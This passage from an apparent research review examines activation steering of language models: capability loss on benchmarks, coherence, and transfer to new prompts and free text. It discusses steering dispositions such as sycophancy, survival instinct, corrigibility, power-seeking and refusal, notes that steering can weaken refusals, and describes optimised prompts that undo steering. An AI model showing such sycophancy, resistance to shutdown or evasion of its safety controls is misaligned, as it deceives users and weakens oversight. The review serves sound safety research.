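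Steering looks worse in other comparisons with prompting. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), the average coherence score was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steered models often produced only the steered behaviour instead of answering the user's question.

The loss of coherence also depends on whether steering amplifies or suppresses a trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested six personas in two models, one of them Qwen2.5 7B, and found that coherence fell earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait. This suggests that a developer can reduce sycophancy with less harm to coherence than they would cause by strengthening a disposition that the model mostly lacks.

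Models of similar size can tolerate very different multipliers. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), which steered sycophancy, found that Mistral 7B wrote usable text at every multiplier tested from −2.5 to 2.5 but no usable text at −6. Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable across the whole range tested. A multiplier that leaves the text usable may still have no clear effect on sycophancy. In one set-up, Llama 3.1 8B was least sycophantic at a multiplier of −1.5, but the difference from no steering was within the margin of error.

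### The reassuring early result

In the founding study, Panickssery and colleagues found that steering Llama 2 13B Chat caused little loss of ability. They tested the model with and without steering on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using ten questions from each subject and reducing each question to two options. Without steering, the model gave the correct option an average probability of 0.63.

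| Vector | Added (+1) | Subtracted (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Corrigibility | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Myopic reward | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 |

They concluded that steering did not significantly affect performance. This conclusion is fair for most of the vectors when added, since a change of one or two points on 570 questions could easily be chance.

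The larger drops removed much of the model's margin over guessing. Guessing between two options scores 0.50, and the unsteered model scored only 0.13 above that. Subtracting the hallucination vector almost halved that margin, to 0.07, and subtracting the sycophancy vector cut it to 0.08. A developer would normally want to subtract these vectors.

The test also covered only mild steering. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of multipliers because they had found that larger ones reduced the quality of the text, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. Their method steers every token after the prompt, and they suggest that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens might give a better trade-off.

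### A budget for lost ability

In November 2026, Raj ran a stricter test on the four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters described earlier, choosing each multiplier so that the loss of ability stayed within a fixed limit.

Three benchmarks count towards the budget: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage). For each benchmark k and multiplier α, Raj estimates the change in accuracy and takes L_k(α), the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. A multiplier is allowed under a budget ε if

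$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

so the steered model has to pass on its worst benchmark, even on a pessimistic reading of the data. For example, suppose accuracy on one benchmark fell by 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.8. That multiplier would fail a budget of 1 percentage point, but it would pass a budget of 3 if the other two benchmarks did too.

Raj then fixed the chosen multiplier and tested it on new questions in 56 settings, one for each combination of model, behaviour and direction. A setting passed if its behavioural effect was still clearly above zero and all three benchmarks were still within the budget.

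| Budget (percentage points) | Settings where some steering was allowed | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

When steering could lower other abilities by at most 1 point, the best choice in 32 of the 56 settings was not to steer. Of the other 24 settings, all but one kept their behavioural effect on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the 1-point limit. Damage to other abilities, rather than a weak effect on behaviour, constrains steering at this level. Raising the limit to 3 points makes a large difference, and raising it further to 5 adds little.

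The 1-point results probably exaggerate the damage. Suppose steering changed 6% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Accuracy would be unchanged, but the confidence interval would still reach more than 1 point below zero, so the multiplier would fail. Raj acknowledges that the strictest limit is sensitive to this noise. Selecting multipliers by this limit adds to the problem, because one that barely qualifies on one set of questions will often fail on another.

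The ranking of the models also changes with the budget. With a 1-point budget, Mistral 7B did best, with 4 of its 5 active settings passing, while all 3 of Llama 2 7B's failed. With a 3-point budget, Qwen2.5 7B did best, with 12 of 14 passing, and Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14. The 1-point figures come from very few settings, so they are weak evidence about which model is more robust.

Steering often lowered MMLU scores the most in Llama 3.1 8B and HellaSwag scores the most in the other three models. Testing only on MMLU, as the founding study did, would therefore miss some of the losses.

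CAA may be able to achieve better figures than Raj's, because the layers were selected only for their effect on behaviour. A neighbouring layer might have changed the behaviour slightly less but done much less damage.

### Abilities outside the budget

Raj also tested two abilities that did not count towards the budget, using the multipliers chosen for the 3-point limit.

The first was predicting ordinary text from Wikipedia articles. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Steering raised perplexity by 6.6% on average, equivalent to going from 10 to about 10.7.

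The second was arithmetic, tested on 64 word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, or six to seven problems. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings, because 64 problems are too few to measure a single setting precisely. The average is more reliable, but less so than if the 56 measurements were independent. They all used the same problems, so if a model happened to do unusually well on these before steering, all 14 settings tested on that model would tend to show a drop.

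Steering could plausibly hurt arithmetic more than the three multiple-choice benchmarks in the budget, because a word problem requires several written steps and steering is applied during all of them. If steering added a 1% chance of error at each of ten steps, the model would solve about 10% fewer problems, compared with about 1% fewer on a test with one step. By the same reasoning, steering could greatly reduce performance on long tasks such as writing software, which none of these tests cover.

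Text prediction and arithmetic both got worse as the relative dose increased. Across all settings, the rank correlation between dose and loss of performance was 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for arithmetic. Within individual models, it was 0.56 to 0.91 for text prediction and about 0.5 for arithmetic. Dose is therefore a useful warning sign, but it can't replace testing the ability a user cares about.

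Hao and colleagues also found that steering Llama 3 8B raised perplexity on almost every topic they tested, even at a multiplier of 1. But they measured perplexity on answers that the unsteered model had written. A vector that changes a model's answers makes its old answers less likely, so part of the increase is the intended effect of steering rather than damage. Raj's test on Wikipedia text mostly avoids this problem.

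No single measure captures all the damage. In *Steering at the Source*, perplexity only partly tracked the loss of coherence, and a standard test of instruction-following missed its early stages. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes 15 measures, including ones for side effects on language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. Safety needs measuring because steering for one disposition can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, although Li and Kasneci found that this side effect can be greatly reduced while keeping most of the intended effect.

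### Do larger models lose less?

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. They steered Llama 3 8B and 70B on 540 questions written to resemble real requests. As the steering multiplier grew, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model than in the 70B model.

However, this compares the models at the same multiplier, and the 70B model needed about three times the 8B model's multiplier to reach its peak effect on two-choice questions. If it also takes three times the multiplier to damage the 70B model's text, the larger model has no advantage. A fair comparison would be the 8B model at a multiplier of 2 and the 70B model at 6, but Hao and colleagues don't report coherence scores for that pair.

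Their own MMLU results suggest the opposite. They steered both models at a multiplier of 2, using vectors built from different numbers of contrast pairs, and averaged the results over the behaviours. The table shows the percentage change from the unsteered score for some of those pair counts.

| Contrast pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 5 | +3.2 | −9.0 |
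| 21 | +2.1 | −13.8 |
| 55 | +3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | +3.7 | −8.4 |

Hao and colleagues label these numbers "degradation", but a negative number must mean a lower MMLU score, so 3.7 is a gain. We can infer this because they state that vectors from more pairs do less damage, and that the best results came from 89 pairs in the 8B model and 55 in the 70B model. The numbers for those pair counts are the highest in their columns.

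With the largest sample, the 70B model's score fell by about 8% and the 8B model's rose by about 4%. The 70B model did worse at every sample size tested.

A multiplier of 2 may perturb the 70B model less than it does a smaller model. That could explain why the 70B model's text stayed more coherent, but its MMLU score should then also have fallen less, and it fell more. To explain the MMLU loss, the same multiplier would have to perturb the 70B model more, which is hard to reconcile with that model needing a larger multiplier to change its behaviour.

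More likely, the two tests measure different things. A wrong answer can be fluent, so a model could lose knowledge without losing coherence. The larger model may also have had more knowledge to lose, since a score that starts closer to chance can't fall as far.

A vector for honesty or power-seeking shouldn't improve a model's knowledge of law or physics, so the 8B model's gain suggests another explanation. The vectors come from activations at answer letters, so they may make a model more likely to reply with a letter at all. That would help only a model that sometimes fails to answer in the expected form. The vectors could also bias a model towards (A) and (B), the only letters in the contrast pairs, over (C) and (D), which MMLU questions normally include as well. Hao and colleagues tested neither possibility. They also used only MMLU's 285 development questions, and their table gives no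 margins of error.

The results for one and two pairs are easier to interpret, because averaging over so few pairs leaves most of each pair's peculiarities in the vector. In the free-text tests, too, single-pair vectors damaged coherence faster than CAA vectors in both models. Using more pairs is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss of fluency and ability, although the benefit levels off well before 100 pairs.

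The OLMo-2 comparison does not support the idea that larger models lose less from steering. The 32B model had a lower joint score, and Deshpande and colleagues found that its average for success and coherence alone was also lower. Because its success was lower too, neither score can show whether steering harmed its text more.

They also report the correlation between steering strength and coherence, which was not consistently stronger at either model size. With CAA vectors for hallucination, it was −0.90 in the 7B model and −0.52 in the 32B model. For sycophancy, it was −0.43 in the 7B model and −0.73 in the 32B model. These correlations don't measure how far coherence fell, so a model with the weaker correlation could still have lost more.

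Steering can also make a model's replies more alike, which a reader who judges them one at a time could easily miss. Deshpande and colleagues measured the variety of words within each reply, and also measured how similar the replies were to one another by checking how well a file of them compressed. Stronger steering made the replies more alike in seven of the eight combinations of model and target, the exception being sycophancy in the 7B model. They describe the loss of diversity across replies as rapid in the 32B model. Variety within single replies fell less consistently.

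Reply length makes the two model sizes harder to compare. As steering grew stronger, the 7B model's replies mostly got shorter and the 32B model's got longer. Longer texts tend to compress better, which makes them look more repetitive. Cutting the replies to a similar length only partly corrects for this.

Deshpande and colleagues trained classifiers on the steered text, and the classifiers' scores give a practical measure of its quality. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they steered the 7B model with CAA at a strength of 0.4, a classifier trained on the resulting hallucinations scored 0.99. At a strength of 0.7, the score was only 0.65. The strongly steered text showed the target behaviour, but it apparently no longer resembled the hallucinations that the classifier had to find. The researchers did not repeat this test with the 32B model.

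*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compares Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, though it steers individual learned features instead of using CAA. Less coherent answers were also less accurate, and the correlation was nearly the same in both models (0.302 and 0.307). Answers with the lowest coherence scores were right 30 to 35% of the time, and those with the highest were right 70 to 90% of the time. The larger model was therefore no better at staying accurate when its text became less coherent. However, coherence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy between answers, so fluent text is weak evidence that a steered model is still accurate.

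Steering can make even a large model less capable at strengths people would use. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty by adding a fixed vector at every token, the strengths that made the model honest also lowered its scores on MMLU and on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The fixed vector also made the model less coherent in conversations of up to ten turns, but the two methods that change only activations on the wrong side of a boundary did not.

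Those selective methods sometimes still reduced ability. Reflecting activations across the boundary preserved ability best. Moving them to a set point did little harm in Qwen3.6 27B, but it lowered the 70B model's scores when the target was honesty. In that model, the activations for ordinary prompts lie close to the boundary or on the dishonest side of it, so the method also changed answers to questions unrelated to honesty.

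## Does steering carry over to new prompts and free-form answers?

A steering vector usually keeps much of its effect when the same questions come with a new system or user prompt. Its effect on a new subject is less predictable and often small. Results vary most for free-form answers. Vectors built from answer letters change some dispositions in these answers but not others, while vectors built from free-form answers seem to work much better.

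### New system and user prompts

Tan and colleagues built vectors under an ordinary system prompt and tested them on questions that came with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. For power-seeking, the instruction told the model that it did or did not want more power and influence. In a harder version, they built the vector under one instruction and tested it under the opposite one. They rescaled the vectors to the same length, so any loss of effect had to come from the vector's direction.

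Behaviours that steered well under the old prompt mostly steered well under the new one. The rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. Average steerability was lower under the new prompt, especially in Qwen. The larger model did worse on both measures, but the two models come from different developers, so size may not be the reason.

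To study when transfer fails, Tan and colleagues compared each transferred vector with one built under the new prompt:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here v_A and v_B are the vectors built under prompts A and B, D_B is the set of test questions under prompt B, and s is steerability. If v_A gives a slope of 0.6 logits per unit of multiplier on D_B and v_B gives 1.0, the relative steerability is 0.6.

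Relative steerability tended to be lower when the new prompt changed the model's unsteered answers more, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). The change in unsteered answers correlated much more strongly with the cosine similarity between the two vectors (−0.63 and −0.86). A prompt that changes the model's default behaviour therefore tends to change the direction that CAA finds, although the old direction often still works fairly well.

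This is a problem because people mostly use steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't already show. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a model to keep customers happy, and a developer adds an anti-sycophancy vector built under a neutral prompt. The company's prompt makes the model more sycophantic, which increases the need for steering but probably also makes the vector less effective. The developer could rebuild the vector under the company's prompt, but they can't do this for every message a user might send.

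The default doesn't fully explain how well steering carries over to new prompts. When Panickssery and colleagues told Llama 2 13B not to let users change it, its corrigibility barely fell, but the corrigibility vector lost most of its effect. Under similar opposing prompts, the refusal vector kept its full effect in logits, the hallucination vector kept about four fifths, and the myopic reward vector kept about half.

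Non-linear steering may work better than ordinary contrastive addition when the system prompt discourages the behaviour. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) compares the two in this setting and reports that the non-linear method did better by 9.6 percentage points on corrigibility, 11.0 on hallucination and 8.9 on myopic reward. The size of these gaps is uncertain because there were only 50 test questions per behaviour, but they suggest that steering can achieve more control than a single fixed vector provides.

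Changing the language is a larger shift. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B towards various concepts in English, then tested the models on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Steering often produced the concepts about as well as in English, but the replies lost more fluency and relevance, which a developer would miss by checking only for the target behaviour.

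An attacker can also look for prompts that defeat a steering vector. Hao and colleagues used an optimisation algorithm to find text that reversed a steered model's answer, and it produced garbled variations on phrases such as "upon further reflection". Users are unlikely to type these strings by accident, so they matter mainly if someone is trying to undo the steering.

### New subjects

Raj tested whether sycophancy vectors transfer between the two subjects that most studies mix together, language-processing research and politics. Raj built a vector from each subject and tested it on both, without retuning the layer or multiplier. Testing four models in both directions of transfer, with positive and negative steering, gave 16 transfer tests.

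The vectors moved sycophancy in the intended direction in 14 of the 16 tests, and the effect was clearly above zero in 9. Most effects were tiny, with a median gain of about 0.01 in probability. The table shows the results for reducing sycophancy, the change a developer would normally want. Positive numbers are reductions in the probability of the sycophantic answer.

| | Research vector, research questions | Research vector, political questions | Political vector, political questions | Political vector, research questions |
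|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.132 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.264 | 0.070 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.037 | −0.026 | −0.017 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.036 | 0.085 | 0.058 | 0.010 |

In nine of the 16 tests, the vector had a clear effect on its own subject, so Raj could calculate how much of that effect carried over to the other subject. The median was 46.5%, but individual figures ranged from about −70% to over 250%, so the median is a poor guide to how much of its effect any one vector will keep on a new subject.

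Some of the high figures probably reflect differences between the research and political questions. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the research vector reduced political sycophancy more than the political vector did. The research questions may have produced a better vector, or political answers may be easier to change in those models. Either way, the two kinds of sycophancy must share something. In Llama 2, however, the research vector did almost nothing on political questions, which suggests the opposite.

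Hallucination vectors transferred more consistently. Raj applied them unchanged to 150 two-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In 7 of 8 tests, they shifted answer probabilities in the intended direction by 0.035 to 0.092, and all 7 effects were clearly above zero. In the eighth, steering Qwen2.5 to be more truthful made it slightly less truthful, though the difference could be due to chance.

Panickssery and colleagues tested the sycophancy vector on a more distant task, TruthfulQA, reasoning that a sycophantic model might repeat a misconception because it expects the user to hold it. In Llama 2 13B, subtracting the vector raised the average probability of the true answer from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the average to 0.57. The effect was much larger on questions about misinformation, where the probability was 0.84 after subtracting the vector and 0.57 after adding it, but it was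 reversed on questions about religion. With 32 categories, a few large differences are likely by chance.

A vector can also fail to transfer because it has little effect to begin with. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint in the prompt, which is a form of honesty. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors built from any of the question sets worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In Qwen 3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, even when the vector was built and tested on the same subject. How similar the vectors' directions were didn't explain these results. One Gemma vector transferred although it pointed in a different direction from the others, and Qwen's vectors had little effect although they were moderately similar.

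### From answer letters to written answers

The founding study gave the first evidence that vectors built from answer letters can change free text. For most behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues removed the answer options from their test questions and let the model write a reply. These are GPT-4's average scores out of 10 for Llama 2 7B:

| | Subtracted (−1) | No steering | Added (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
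| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Myopic reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct (accepting shutdown) | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| AI coordination | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

In free-form answers, five of the seven behaviours shifted as intended both when the vector was added and when it was subtracted. Subtracting the AI coordination vector slightly raised the score instead of lowering it. Refusal didn't change at all, even though the same vector had raised the probability of the refusing letter from 0.42 to 0.89 across the same range. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA generalises to free text in all cases, which overstates the results for these two behaviours.

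Corrigibility rose by nearly two points but was still below the middle of the scale. Sycophancy more than doubled, but only from 0.58 to 1.26, so the average reply still put accuracy well ahead of agreement.

Raj repeated the comparison for three behaviours in four models, using 24 prompts per behaviour and multipliers that had stayed within the 3-point limit on lost ability. The scores are out of 4.

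| | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose and fell with the steering multiplier, and negative steering lowered it by almost a quarter of the full scale. This is a substantial change for a disposition that has often been hard to shift when measured by multiple-choice answers. Steering had a larger effect on prompts about research than on prompts about politics.

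Subtracting the refusal vector made the models refuse less, but adding it didn't make them refuse more. Hallucination rose with steering in either direction. This may be because steering made the models slightly less accurate, and the judge counted the resulting errors as hallucination. If so, steering a model against hallucination could increase the number of false claims it makes.

Some of Llama 3.1 8B's free-form replies had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that two-choice questions can't reveal. This happened on 7 of 24 prompts when Raj steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered towards hallucination. No other model failed this way. The scores above exclude these prompts.

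### New questions and written answers together

In deployment, a model usually has to write an answer to an unfamiliar question. Hao and colleagues tested steering in this setting with 540 questions, 60 for each of nine behaviours, which the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote to resemble real requests. Half required the steered model to choose between two courses of action, such as following instructions exactly or using its own judgement. The rest were open-ended, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis.

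Steering had no clear effect on either kind of question in Llama 3 8B or 70B, though Hao and colleagues point to a slight upward slope between multipliers of −2 and 2, which may be a weak effect. The same vectors had worked on held-out questions from the original sets, and their peak effect was equally strong in both models. On this test, steering carried over to new questions no better in the larger model.

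The scoring method could hide a real effect. It multiplied the behaviour score by the coherence score, so a loss of coherence could cancel out a gain in the behaviour. It also averaged the results over all nine behaviours, six of which were personality traits or political bias, so a gain in corrigibility alone would barely show.

Nobody compared the grades from the judge, Llama 3 70B, with human ratings. Some questions may also be poor tests of the disposition. For example, a model's opinion about how human leaders should act in a crisis is weak evidence of whether the model seeks power for itself.

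These problems make the result less certain, but they probably don't fully explain it. Averaging over behaviours did not hide the effect on the original questions. If steering had changed most behaviours as strongly in the new setting, the judge would have had to miss the change in both models and on both kinds of question. The effect probably shrank a lot, but not necessarily to zero.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) found a more mixed pattern for writing style. It built persona-style vectors for 36 traits, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It tuned the vectors on short questions like those used to create them, then applied them while the models summarised documents and wrote emails.

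Many traits became weaker in the new tasks, more often in summaries than in emails. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a strong style is less natural in summaries because they are usually impersonal. In both models, second-person writing transferred poorly, while tweet-like writing became stronger. The researchers used different judges and scales for the two settings, so the exact size of each change is unreliable. But the differences between traits suggest that transfer depends on how well a behaviour suits the new task, as well as on the vector.

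### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree partly because Panickssery and colleagues removed the answer options but mostly kept the original questions, while Hao and colleagues also changed the questions. Both results could be correct if a vector loses some of its effect with each change.

The examples used to produce the vector seem to matter even more. CAA records activations at an answer letter, whereas a written reply runs to hundreds of tokens. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors directly from written replies. For each behaviour, they collected 128 pairs of replies, using one system prompt to encourage the behaviour and another to encourage its opposite. They then removed the system prompts, averaged the activations over each reply, and took the difference between the two kinds of reply.

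The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, on 32 new prompts before and after adding the vector. Hundia and colleagues chose the layer and multiplier using separate prompts.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.59 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 1.00 | 0.38 → 0.99 |
| Myopic reward | 0.33 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.85 | 0.39 → 1.00 |
| Hallucination | 0.28 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.98 | 0.15 → 0.86 |
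| Sycophancy | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.39 → 0.89 | 0.41 → 0.89 |
| Survival instinct | 0.12 → 0.87 | 0.23 → 0.76 | 0.39 → 0.45 |

These effects are far larger than those in the founding study, where the corrigibility vector raised the score from 0.28 to 0.47 on the same scale. The studies used different models and judges, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

Steering also depends on where in the text researchers record the activations. Vectors averaged over the replies barely changed survival instinct in Qwen3.5. When Hundia and colleagues instead recorded activations just before the reply began, with the system prompts still in place, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.99. Vectors from the last token of each reply were the weakest overall. A disposition that seems impossible to steer in free text may therefore be steerable with a different vector.

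Steering strength probably explains some of the gap too. Hundia and colleagues tried multipliers up to 10 and accepted a setting if at least 29 of the 32 replies were at least somewhat fluent. Raj stopped at 2 and also limited the drop in performance on three ability tests. Some of Hundia and colleagues' best settings might have exceeded Raj's limits. However, their fluency check guards against a judge mistaking nonsense for hallucination, an error that could affect other studies.

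Their results show that steering can strongly change free-form answers. The training and test prompts were of the same kind, so the results don't show that a vector transfers to new situations. The experiments only added vectors, so they also don't show how well the method reduces sycophancy or hallucination.

Methods for checking whether steering worked have a similar transfer problem. Hundia and colleagues took the midpoint between the two groups of training examples and measured which side of it each steered answer fell on. This identified the successes almost perfectly for corrigibility, myopic reward and hallucination when the answers were letters, but it was unreliable in free text. A developer would therefore still need to read the free-text replies or have a model judge them.

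It is still unclear how model size affects whether steering carries over. Hao and colleagues tested free text at 8B and 70B, but their CAA vectors came from answer letters. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector worked on new written scenarios in Llama 3.3 70B, so a 70B model can be steered in free text when the vector comes from similar situations. Researchers could build vectors from written replies in both Llama 3 8B and 70B and test them on Hao and colleagues' questions. This would show whether the earlier failure came from the questions or the vectors.
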